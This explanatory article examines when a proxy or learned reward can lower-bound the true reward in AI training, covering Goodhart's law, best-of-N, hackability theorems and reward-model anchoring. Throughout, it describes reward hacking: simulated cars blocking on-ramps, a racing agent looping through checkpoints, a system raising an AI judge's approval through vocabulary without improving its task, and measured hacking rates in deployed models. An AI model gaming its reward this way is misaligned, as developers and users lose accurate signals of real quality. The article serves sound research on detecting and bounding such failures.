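# When a proxy or learned reward can be used to lower-bound the true reward

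## Proxy rewards, true rewards and expected value

Developers train and evaluate AI systems with numerical scores called rewards. They would like to use the *true reward*, the score an output deserves given their real aims. They usually can't, because no program can compute how correct, useful and safe an answer is overall. Instead they use a *proxy reward*, a score that a program can compute. Much AI safety research studies what happens when a system becomes very good at earning the proxy reward.

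Suppose a language model answers medical questions, and a *reward model*, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of quality, scores its answers between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.8, and a clinic wants to know whether the real quality is at least that high. It can't tell from the average alone, because the reward model's scores may be too low or too high. For example, the language model may have learned phrasings that the reward model overrates, and its real quality could then be far below 0.8. To put a lower bound on real quality, the clinic needs a reason to believe that the proxy does not overstate it, or a known limit on the overstatement that it can subtract from 0.8.

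### Policies and expected value

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each output y in each situation x. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as x and the reply as y. Write R(x, y) for the true reward of an output and R̂(x, y) for its proxy reward. The *expected value* of a policy is the average reward of what it does:

J(π, R) = E[R(x, y)]

Here x ranges over the situations the system meets, weighted by how often they occur, and y over the outputs of π. J(π, R̂) is the same average under the proxy. The clinic has an estimate of J(π, R̂) and wants to know about J(π, R). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses nearly the same notation and calls the true reward an idealisation. Researchers estimate it with expert review or independently written tests, which are also imperfect.

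The *reference policy*, π₀, is a known policy used as a baseline, usually the model before optimisation. *Regret* is the true value of the best available policy minus that of the chosen policy.

Many tasks take more than one step. A system that drives a car or doses insulin acts again and again, and each action affects the states it meets next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, handle this with the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there:

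μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9 the first step gets weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and so on; the factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to 1. A state–action pair earns the same reward whenever it occurs, so one can add up the rewards pair by pair instead of step by step, and the policy's discounted return becomes

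J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

with the sum running over all pairs. This is again an average of rewards. An inequality that holds for averages over prompts and replies therefore carries over to long tasks, with (s, a) in place of (x, y).

### Where proxies come from

Some proxies are formulas that designers write by hand. In a traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues use, a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated as long as people drive as usual.

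Where nobody can write a formula, developers collect comparisons. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset: asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator preferred the second. The usual statistical model of such choices, due to Bradley and Terry, assumes that the probability of preferring reply y to reply y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

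P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

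The third source is an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or unit tests for code. Developers often call these rewards "verifiable", but Shang, Strauss and colleagues classify them as imperfect proxies in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). The mathematics checks mostly ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and unit tests never cover everything a program should do.

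### Two ways of optimising a proxy

*Best-of-N* draws N outputs from the reference policy for the same prompt, scores each with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Increasing N makes the search more extensive.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself. The model produces outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, and so maximise

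J(π, R̂) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R̂/τ) and rescales. An output that scores τ higher than another thus gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With a small τ, almost all the probability ends up on whatever the proxy ranks highest.

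### Why optimisation finds the overstatements

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart’s Law*). The corresponding failure in machine learning is *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term for training that converges on unintended, high-reward solutions.

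The proxy reward R̂ is the true reward R plus an error, R̂ − R, so an output can score highly because either is large. Selecting for a high R̂ therefore tends to select for a high error as well. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this the regressional form of the law. If the true reward and the error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which an output's proxy score exceeds the mean is due to error.

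The effect occurs even when the scores are unbiased. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each with an independent error of mean zero and standard deviation one, and takes the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, but this is a little too strong for the overstatement, which Smith and Winkler correct by using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation. If the prior and the assumed errors are right, the chosen option's true value equals its adjusted estimate on average. Those assumptions are doubtful when a reward model scores outputs of a kind nobody has rated.

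In the zero-value example, the analyst is misled but loses nothing, since all three options are equally good. Selection does damage when the outputs that the proxy overstates are also bad. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces three possible replies, with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious component, and it ranks the rare, worst reply first and the best reply second. It looks informative on ordinary outputs because it orders the two common replies correctly. The paper uses the example for reinforcement learning, but the same numbers can be applied to best-of-N. The rare reply is selected whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

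| N | Chance of returning the worst reply | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 |

The average proxy score rises with N throughout the table, but true quality peaks at N = 4 and by N = 19 is lower than it would be without the search. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, true value under best-of-N can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (as in the table), or fall and then rise. Improvement at small N is therefore weak evidence about what happens at large N.

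Reward hacking can also take a system into situations where the proxy never tracked the true reward. In the traffic simulator, unconstrained optimisation of average speed taught the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely cause this. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 for the human-like reference policy, −57.38 after optimising the proxy, and −0.93 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the true reward fell in all five environments they tested. In other cases, the proxy rises and the true reward stays the same. Wahi reports that a revised prompt, which used the AI judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the rate at which the judge approved a system's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task,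 did not change.

Shang and colleagues prove that a wrong reward on an output the initial policy almost never produces has a negligible effect on gradient training, and that some errors even speed up learning by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs. The first result is limited because the probability that counts as "almost never" shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Hacking rates still vary widely among current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security startup Gray Swan measured rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and double figures for several other developers' models.

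### A floor, an improvement, a limit on regret

Papers on reward hacking offer guarantees of three kinds, and it is easy to take one for another.

A *floor* is a number, computed from the proxy, that the true expected value cannot fall below. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (Ishikawa and Tamano, 2026) constructs one for rules that assign patients to treatments. The recorded reward may overstate the true reward, so the paper assumes that it does so by at most a known amount, U. The method subtracts U from each recorded reward, replaces any negative result with zero (the true reward cannot be negative on the paper's scale), and averages the results. If U is large enough, the reduced reward never exceeds the true one, so its average is a floor for every treatment rule.

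An *improvement guarantee* compares the policy with the reference policy and has the form J(π, R) ≥ J(π₀, R), sometimes with a stated margin. Laidlaw and colleagues derive such a margin from the gain in proxy value minus a penalty for distance from the reference policy. A *limit on regret* compares the policy with the best one available. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves such limits for best-of-N and for a more cautious algorithm. These limits depend on the reward model's average squared error and on how likely the reference policy is to produce good responses.

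None of these guarantees implies the others. A policy with a floor of 0.8 may still be worse than a reference policy worth 0.9, since its true value could be anything from 0.8 up. A policy that improves true value from 0.3 to 0.4 may still be too poor to deploy, and one with a regret of 0.05 is worth only 0.15 if the best available policy is worth 0.2. With additional information, one guarantee can give another. An improvement over a reference policy whose true value is known gives a floor, and if the true value can't exceed 1, a floor of 0.8 limits regret to 0.2.

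The difference matters most when the proxy is off by a constant. Suppose R̂ = R + 0.3 for every output, a version of an example in Wahi. Optimising this proxy is harmless because it ranks all outputs as the true reward does, so maximising it gives zero regret. But it overstates the true reward by 0.3 every time, so it is not a lower bound. A proxy that gives every output 0 is a valid lower bound if the reward scale starts at 0, but it can't help anyone choose between outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a proxy as misspecified only when it fails to preserve the true ordering, so R + 0.3 passes. It would also pass the standard test of reward models, ranking accuracy, which is the share of test cases in which the model scores the better output above the worse. A model can score perfectly on this test while overstating the true reward by any amount.

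### The assumption of a numerical scale

All of this assumes that a true reward exists and is a number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out what this requires. Expected reward can represent a person's preferences between outcomes, and between gambles over outcomes, if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness), and their preferences never form a cycle (transitivity). Mixing the same third outcome into both gambles doesn't change which one they prefer (independence). For any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good (continuity). Rewards for single steps of a long task need a fifth axiom, about how preferences respond to delay.

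Completeness is a strong assumption when an output has to serve several values at once. It allows someone to be indifferent between justice and mercy but not to leave them unranked, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a scalar reward rules out incomparable or incommensurable goals. Someone who thinks that a medical answer's honesty and kindness have no common measure should read R as the score under one stated trade-off between them, and any lower bound on R as relative to that trade-off.

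Even when the axioms hold, preferences determine the reward only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. Improvement and regret are differences between two true values, so moving the zero changes neither. A lower bound compares a proxy value with a true value, so the inequality R̂ ≤ R is meaningful only if both use the same zero and unit. Comparisons between outputs give only differences in reward, so a reward model trained on them alone has an arbitrary zero.

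## What follows when the proxy never exceeds the true reward

A proxy is a *pointwise lower bound* if R̂(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) for every situation x and every output y, with both rewards on the same scale. The expected proxy value of any policy is then a floor for its expected true value. To prove this, subtract one expected value from the other:

J(π, R) − J(π, R̂) = E_π[R(x, y) − R̂(x, y)]

Here E_π is the average over the situations that occur and the outputs that π produces. The quantity inside the brackets is never negative, so its average isn't either, and therefore

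J(π, R̂) ≤ J(π, R)

The proof assumes nothing about π, so it also covers the policy that maximises the proxy, however extensive the search that found it. In Smith and Winkler's example, picking the highest estimate favoured those that were too high. A pointwise lower bound has no scores that are too high, so a search can't find any. If the clinic's reward model never overstated quality, an average score of 0.8 would guarantee a true quality of at least 0.8, whether the developers had used best-of-4, best-of-100 or reinforcement learning. (The clinic would still have to allow for sampling error, because it estimates the average from a limited number of prompts.)

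Ishikawa and Tamano state the same inequality for their treatment rules, but they require the ordering only "almost surely", which permits exceptions that have probability zero. They also point out that subtracting an allowance for error doesn't change the ranking of the rules if it lowers every rule's value equally. The ranking can change if the allowance is larger for one treatment than for another, or if the method replaces some negative results with zero.

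### The exact condition

The pointwise ordering is more than a floor strictly needs. Write D = R̂ − R for the proxy's error. Expected value is linear in the reward, so J(π, R̂) − J(π, R) = J(π, D), and one can treat D as a reward function in its own right. The policy that earns the most of it is the policy whose value the proxy overstates most. The proxy value is therefore a floor for every policy exactly when

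max_π J(π, D) ≤ 0

When each task is a single reply, a policy can choose its reply to every prompt but not which prompts arrive. The condition then becomes E_x[max_y D(x, y)] ≤ 0, meaning that the largest overstatement available on each prompt, averaged over prompts, is at most zero.

Suppose half of the clinic's prompts concern dosage and half concern diet. On dosage questions, the reward model overstates one kind of reply by 0.1 and no reply by more. On diet questions, it understates every reply by 0.3. If a policy gave the overstated reply to every dosage question, the proxy would still understate its average value by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. No policy's value is understated by less, so the proxy gives a lower bound for every policy even though some individual scores are too high. This bound fails once dosage questions make up more than 75% of the prompts, whereas the pointwise ordering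 holds for any mix. If there is only one prompt, the two conditions are equivalent, because a policy can give an overstated reply every time.

In a task with many steps, understatement at steps the system can't avoid may make up for overstatement elsewhere. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the proxy understates the first step by 0.2 whatever the system does, and it overstates one later action by 0.1. If the system can take that action only once, at the second step, the discounted overstatement is 0.09, which is less than 0.2, so the proxy's total is still a lower bound on the true total. If the system can repeat the action forever from the second step on, the discounted overstatements add up to 0.9 and the bound fails. Loops like this occur. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) mentions a racing agent that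 keeps circling through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

Checking the exact condition means solving a reinforcement learning problem whose reward includes the unknown true reward R, so the condition is useful mainly for understanding what can go wrong. In practice, someone who wants a lower bound will usually aim for the pointwise ordering, in which the proxy never exceeds R, or for a limit on how badly that ordering fails.

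### When the proxy sometimes overstates

The *excess* is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, max(R̂ − R, 0). At every output the proxy is at most the true reward plus the excess. Averaging gives

J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̂) − E_π[excess]

If the excess is never larger than some number M, its average is at most M times the probability that there is any excess at all:

J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̂) − M · Pr_π(R̂ > R)

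For example, if the clinic knows that the reward model overrates at most 10% of the system's answers, and none of them by more than 0.5, then an average score of 0.8 guarantees an average true quality of at least 0.75. The true average may well be higher, since the bound doesn't account for answers that the reward model underrates.

Both the average and the probability are taken under π, the policy the clinic wants to judge. This is easy to get wrong, because people often measure a reward model's errors on outputs from the model before optimisation. In the earlier example, three replies have probabilities 49%, 49% and 2% and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the proxy gives the two common replies their true quality and the rare one a score of 1. The excess on the rare reply is 0.6, but the original model produces it so rarely that the average excess is only 0.012. Best-of-100 returns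 it 87% of the time, which raises the average excess to 0.52. The proxy value under best-of-100 is 0.987. Subtracting the excess measured on the original model would give a floor of 0.975, while the true value is 0.466. Applying a measurement from one policy to another requires a limit on how much the two policies differ.

### A railway junction

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two switches at a junction with two approaching trains. People most want both trains to go straight. Turning one train delays it, and turning both makes them collide. The paper gives the human value of each outcome and a catastrophic proxy, which agrees with the human values except at the crash. The low proxy in this table is an addition to the paper's example.

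| Outcome | True reward | Low proxy | Overstating proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The low proxy never exceeds the true reward. An agent that maximises it turns train 2, which has a certified value of 0.65 and a true value of 0.7. The best outcome is worth 0.9, so the regret is 0.2. An agent that maximises the overstating proxy causes the crash, which has the highest proxy value in the table, 1.0, but a true value of zero, so the regret is 0.9.

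Cross and colleagues judge a proxy by the share of outcomes on which it differs from the human value, and prove that a proxy can be catastrophic even when that share is very small. By this measure, the overstating proxy is better than the low proxy because it is wrong about one outcome in four rather than two. The measure counts all errors equally, but only an overstatement can make a bad outcome look better than it is.

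The overstating proxy can still certify a policy if we have separate evidence of how often that policy crashes, which the proxy can't provide. Suppose the agent lets both trains go straight 99% of the time and crashes them 1% of the time. Its proxy value is 0.901. The proxy exceeds the true reward by 1.0 at the crash and by zero elsewhere, so the average excess is 0.01. Subtracting this from the proxy value gives a floor of 0.891, which here equals the true value.

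### Why a hackable proxy can still give a floor

Going from both trains straight to only train 2 turning raises the low proxy from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.7. By a well-known definition this makes the proxy *hackable*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

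J(π, R̂) < J(π′, R̂) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R)

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and no increase in expected proxy value can lower expected true value. Unhackability depends only on how the two rewards rank policies, whereas a floor depends on the values they assign, so neither property implies the other. The low proxy gives a floor but is hackable. The proxy R + 0.3 from the previous section is unhackable, since it ranks policies exactly as R does, but gives no floor.

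Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Both proxies are pointwise lower bounds, because each only leaves out rewards that are never negative. A robot that maximises the attic-only proxy may do less cleaning than its owner would like, but a proxy score of 1 guarantees a true value of at least 1.

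Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else has a proxy value of 0.6 and a true value of 0.6. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5 has a lower proxy value, 0.5, but a higher true value, 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is nearly unavoidable. A reward is *trivial* if it gives all policies the same value. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it, then two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they put all the policies in the same order. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that choose actions at random with any probabilities, the set of all nearly optimal policies, and the set of all nearly deterministic ones.

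The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, which are its occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ. For a given reward function, the direction in which value rises fastest is therefore the same everywhere in the space of visit counts. If this direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in visit counts raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. Since all small variations of some policy are available, making such a change to that policy gives another available policy, and the two form a hackable pair.

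A finite set of policies may contain no pair for which the proxy rises while the true reward falls. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently from the true reward, for instance by ranking two policies as equal when their true rewards differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which also derives the near-impossibility theorem by a different route, shows that this finite result requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a straight line. Along a line, each reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two non-trivial rewards order the policies either identically or in exact reverse.

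None of this rules out a lower bound. A policy's expected total reward is a linear function of its visit counts, and the possible visit counts form a bounded region, so a proxy can slope in a different direction from the true reward and still lie below it throughout. If the true reward is never negative, any proxy whose scores lie between 0 and 1 becomes a lower bound when 1 is subtracted from every score. This doesn't change which policies the proxy prefers, so the proxy is exactly as hackable as before. The resulting bound is at most zero, so it adds nothing to the assumption that the true reward is never negative. A lower bound always exists when rewards are bounded, but it is difficult to get one high enough to be useful.

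A tight floor also limits how serious the reversals can be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which is mainly about errors in simulated environments, proposes ignoring a reversal unless the two policies' values differ by more than some tolerance ε in both models. The same idea works for rewards. Suppose the true value of every policy exceeds its proxy value by between 0 and g. When moving from one policy to another raises the proxy value by a and lowers the true value by b, the gap between them shrinks by a + b, so a + b is at most g. A proxy with a small g may therefore be hackable in the strict sense, but only by small amounts. In the railway example, g is 0.3, and the reversal between the top two outcomes has a = 0.05 and b = 0.2.

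Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", though they also write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The first conclusion doesn't follow if "safely" means that the true value stays above an acceptable level, because a hackable proxy can still guarantee a floor above that level. Their own discussion of the definition's strictness supports this. The definition counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value as evidence of hackability. Their example is a dishwashing robot that might, in principle, solve climate change. They worry much less about these policies than about the reverse, because optimisation is unlikely to find them. A lower bound allows many such policies, but rules out any policy whose proxy value is higher than its true value.

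### When a floor proves an improvement

A floor shows that a new policy π is better than the reference policy π₀ if it lies above the reference policy's true value:

J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̂) > J(π₀, R)

This requires knowing J(π₀, R), or at least an upper bound on it. Developers may be able to get one by having experts evaluate a sample of the reference policy's outputs, which is much easier than evaluating every policy training might produce. In the railway example, a developer whose current system turns only train 1 (true value 0.4) can safely switch to turning train 2, which the low proxy certifies at 0.65. A developer whose current system lets both trains go straight should keep it, because no option has a certificate above 0.9.

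Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true value than the reference policy. A policy whose certificate exceeds the reference policy's true value therefore can't be reward hacking in this sense, even if the proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

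Keeping the old policy as an option makes the choice safe. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the old one. The old policy's improvement over itself is zero, so the largest guaranteed improvement can't be negative. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) similarly estimates a new policy's gain on a test sample, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and adopts the new policy only if the result is positive. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its rate of false adoptions stayed at or below 5%.

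Comparing proxy values with each other is not enough. Turning train 2 has a higher low-proxy value than letting both trains go straight, and is worse. The comparison works if the bound is *tight* at the reference policy, meaning that J(π₀, R̂) = J(π₀, R). Any policy with a higher proxy value then has a higher true value:

J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̂) > J(π₀, R̂) = J(π₀, R)

If the proxy understates the reference policy's value by an amount s, the true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus s. For the developer who turns only train 1, s is zero and the proxy improvement is 0.25, so the true improvement must be at least 0.25, and it is actually 0.3. For the developer who lets both trains go straight, s is 0.3 and the proxy improvement is 0.05, so the bound guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 0.25, and the actual loss is 0.2.

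A bound on the proxy's errors in both directions also gives an improvement guarantee, but often a weaker one. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that over a task of H steps, the true improvement is at least the proxy improvement minus 2H times the largest error. The low proxy's largest error is 0.3, so in a one-step task this bound subtracts 0.6 from every proxy improvement. The bound is then too weak to show that switching from turning train 1 to turning train 2 is an improvement, although the one-sided floor shows this easily.

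*Minorisation-maximisation* is the method of repeatedly maximising a tight lower bound. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) uses it to prove that a reinforcement learning algorithm never makes a policy worse. Changing a policy also changes which states it visits, so the paper's lower bound estimates the new policy's value from the states that the old policy visits, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two policies. When the policies are identical, the penalty is zero and the bound equals the true objective. Each round starts from this point, so maximising the bound can't lower the objective.

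The penalty is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof multiplies the KL divergence by 39,600 times the largest *advantage*, which is how much better or worse a single action can be than the policy's usual behaviour. Schulman and colleagues write that this would make the steps very small, so their practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a looser limit on the average divergence, which the proof doesn't cover. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a version for language models, where the penalty grows roughly with the square of the reply's length. For a reply of 1,000 tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, shifting 0.1% of the probability at each token can incur a penalty of about 2, the full range of the rewards.

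Both theorems apply to whatever reward the training algorithm receives. If that is a reward model, they guarantee that the proxy value won't fall, but the true value still could. For the guarantee to extend to the true reward, the reward model would have to match it on average over the reference policy's outputs and never overestimate it on any others.

### What it takes to have low regret

A floor alone doesn't limit regret, as with the proxy that gives every output 0. The missing requirement appears when one compares the chosen policy π̂ with the best policy π* and splits the regret into three parts:

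J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R) = [J(π*, R) − J(π*, R̂)] + [J(π*, R̂) − J(π̂, R̂)] + [J(π̂, R̂) − J(π̂, R)]

From left to right, the brackets measure how much the proxy understates the best policy's reward, how much lower the chosen policy's proxy reward is than the best policy's, and how much the proxy overstates the chosen policy's reward. If each is at most ε, the regret is at most 3ε.

With a pointwise lower bound, the overstatement of the chosen policy is zero or negative. If the chosen policy also maximises the proxy, its shortfall on the proxy is zero or negative too, so the regret is at most the amount by which the proxy understates the best policy. In the railway example, the proxy understates the best policy by 0.3 and the other two brackets are −0.05 each, so the regret is 0.2.

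Understating the reward of outputs that the best policy never produces therefore doesn't raise this limit on regret. A designer could give every harmful or doubtful reply the lowest possible score without raising it, provided the proxy still scored the best replies accurately. Lowering the scores of the best replies can raise the limit, and a blanket effort to make the proxy safer may do that. A medical reward model that penalised every unusual answer would be less likely to overrate a wrong one, but it would also underrate the correct answer to an unusual case. Actual regret can be lower than the limit. For example, the proxy R − 0.3 understates the best policy's reward by 0.3 but causes no regret.

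π* can be any policy that the developers want to match, such as a human expert's, because the calculation doesn't require it to be the best policy. With an expert's policy, the result limits how far the AI system can fall below the expert, and the developers can check directly whether the proxy underrates the expert's work. They can't check this for the best possible policy, because they don't know what it would do.

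### Which errors matter during training

The calculations so far compare finished policies, but an error in the proxy can also affect how quickly training finds a good one. Shang and colleagues classify such errors as harmful, benign or beneficial in policy-gradient training, the usual way to apply reinforcement learning to language models. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified model in which each output's probability depends on a fixed set of features.

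Training raises an output's probability when its proxy reward is above the policy's current average, and the increase is proportional to the probability the output already has. An output that scores below the initial average therefore gains little, and its exact score hardly matters. Shang and colleagues call underestimating such an output's reward benign, except when the output is one of the best available, since training would then miss it. The regret calculation has the same exception.

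The errors that help are those that understate the reward of mediocre outputs. In one of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the best output starts with a probability of 1% and the mediocre one with 20%, the average reward is −0.62. Each output's push is its probability times how far its reward is above that average, which comes to 0.016 for the best output and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output therefore grows far faster and takes up nearly all the probability, after which progress almost stops. If the proxy gives the mediocre output −1 instead of 0.8, the policy avoids this delay and moves straight to the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long when the best output is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes that the outputs have unrelated features.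 If the best and mediocre outputs resemble each other, learning one can help with learning the other.

A proxy that overstates the true reward can harm training in at least two ways. Giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad output a middling reward can stall training around it, even when the best output still has the highest score. One experiment tested the second effect by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, awarding half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. If only full success has value, the half point overstates the true reward for following one instruction.

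A pointwise lower bound on the true reward can still rank a bad output above the best one if it understates the best output badly enough. But because it can't overstate the bad output, the resulting policy has a low proxy value as well as a low true value. A designer who sees the low score can then improve the proxy. A proxy that overstates the true reward can conceal the same failure by giving the bad output a high score.

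The classification has only modest predictive power so far. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and tested whether a version of ranking accuracy that ignores probably harmless errors could predict which reward model would work best. It usually did better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. (A separate reward model stood in for the true reward.)

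Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy *overly optimistic* if it is never below the true reward, which makes it an upper bound. They write that over-optimistic rewards cover most examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking and "exactly constitute" the harmful errors that Shang and colleagues identify. The second claim is too strong. If R is the true reward, the proxy R + 0.3 is overly optimistic everywhere but harmless, and a proxy that understates the best output can do harm without any optimism. Their repair method still makes good use of the difference between overstating and understating rewards. It uses people's comparisons of the optimised policy's behaviour with a reference policy's to learn a correction to the proxy. When the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise that of the better one. In their reward-hacking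 benchmarks it matched or outperformed every alternative they tried. Correcting the overstatements that the comparisons reveal moves the proxy towards a lower bound but doesn't establish that it has become one.

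## Building a lower bound from known structure

A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero, and this zero can differ from prompt to prompt. If someone adds 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry model's predictions stay the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write such a change as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

where c is any function of the prompt. Both versions fit the comparisons equally well and select the same reply under best-of-N. Their expected values differ by the average of c(x), which is the same for every policy but can move a floor to any value at all.

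The unit of reward depends on an assumption about noise in raters' judgements. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that raters' random errors follow a logistic distribution with a scale of one. Under this assumption, a reply that wins 73% of comparisons is one unit better than its rival. If the raters are actually half as noisy, the same 73% corresponds to half a unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can't determine the unit when a model must also learn the noise, because doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

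Perfectly consistent raters would reveal even less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited noiseless comparisons determine only the order of the options. If the comparisons are noisy, they also determine the size of each reward gap, because people make more mistakes when two options are close, but only if we know exactly how the error rate depends on the gap. In practice, raters also pay uneven attention and have habits, such as preferring familiar formats. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, without further restrictions, comparisons can't separate the effects of attention and habit from those of reward.

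Comparisons of whole multi-step tasks also can't show which step earned the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 0.9 at the first step is worth the same as a reward of 1 at the second. A lower bound on expected value needs only the discounted total, but the zero point of that total is arbitrary unless raters also compare behaviour with an empty sequence of steps, whose total is zero by definition.

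### Anchoring the scale

Absolute ratings are the most direct anchor. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits quality scores for paintings to experts' comparisons and penalises scores that differ from the experts' median rating of each painting on a 1–5 scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured what ratings add on a public dataset of replies rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained matched reward models with and without a term that pulls each prompt's average score towards its average rating, then kept each model's highest-scoring 30% of replies across all prompts. At the larger of two model sizes, the anchored model ordered slightly fewer same-prompt pairs correctly (75.3% against 76.1%), but the replies it selected had an average rating 0.118 points higher.

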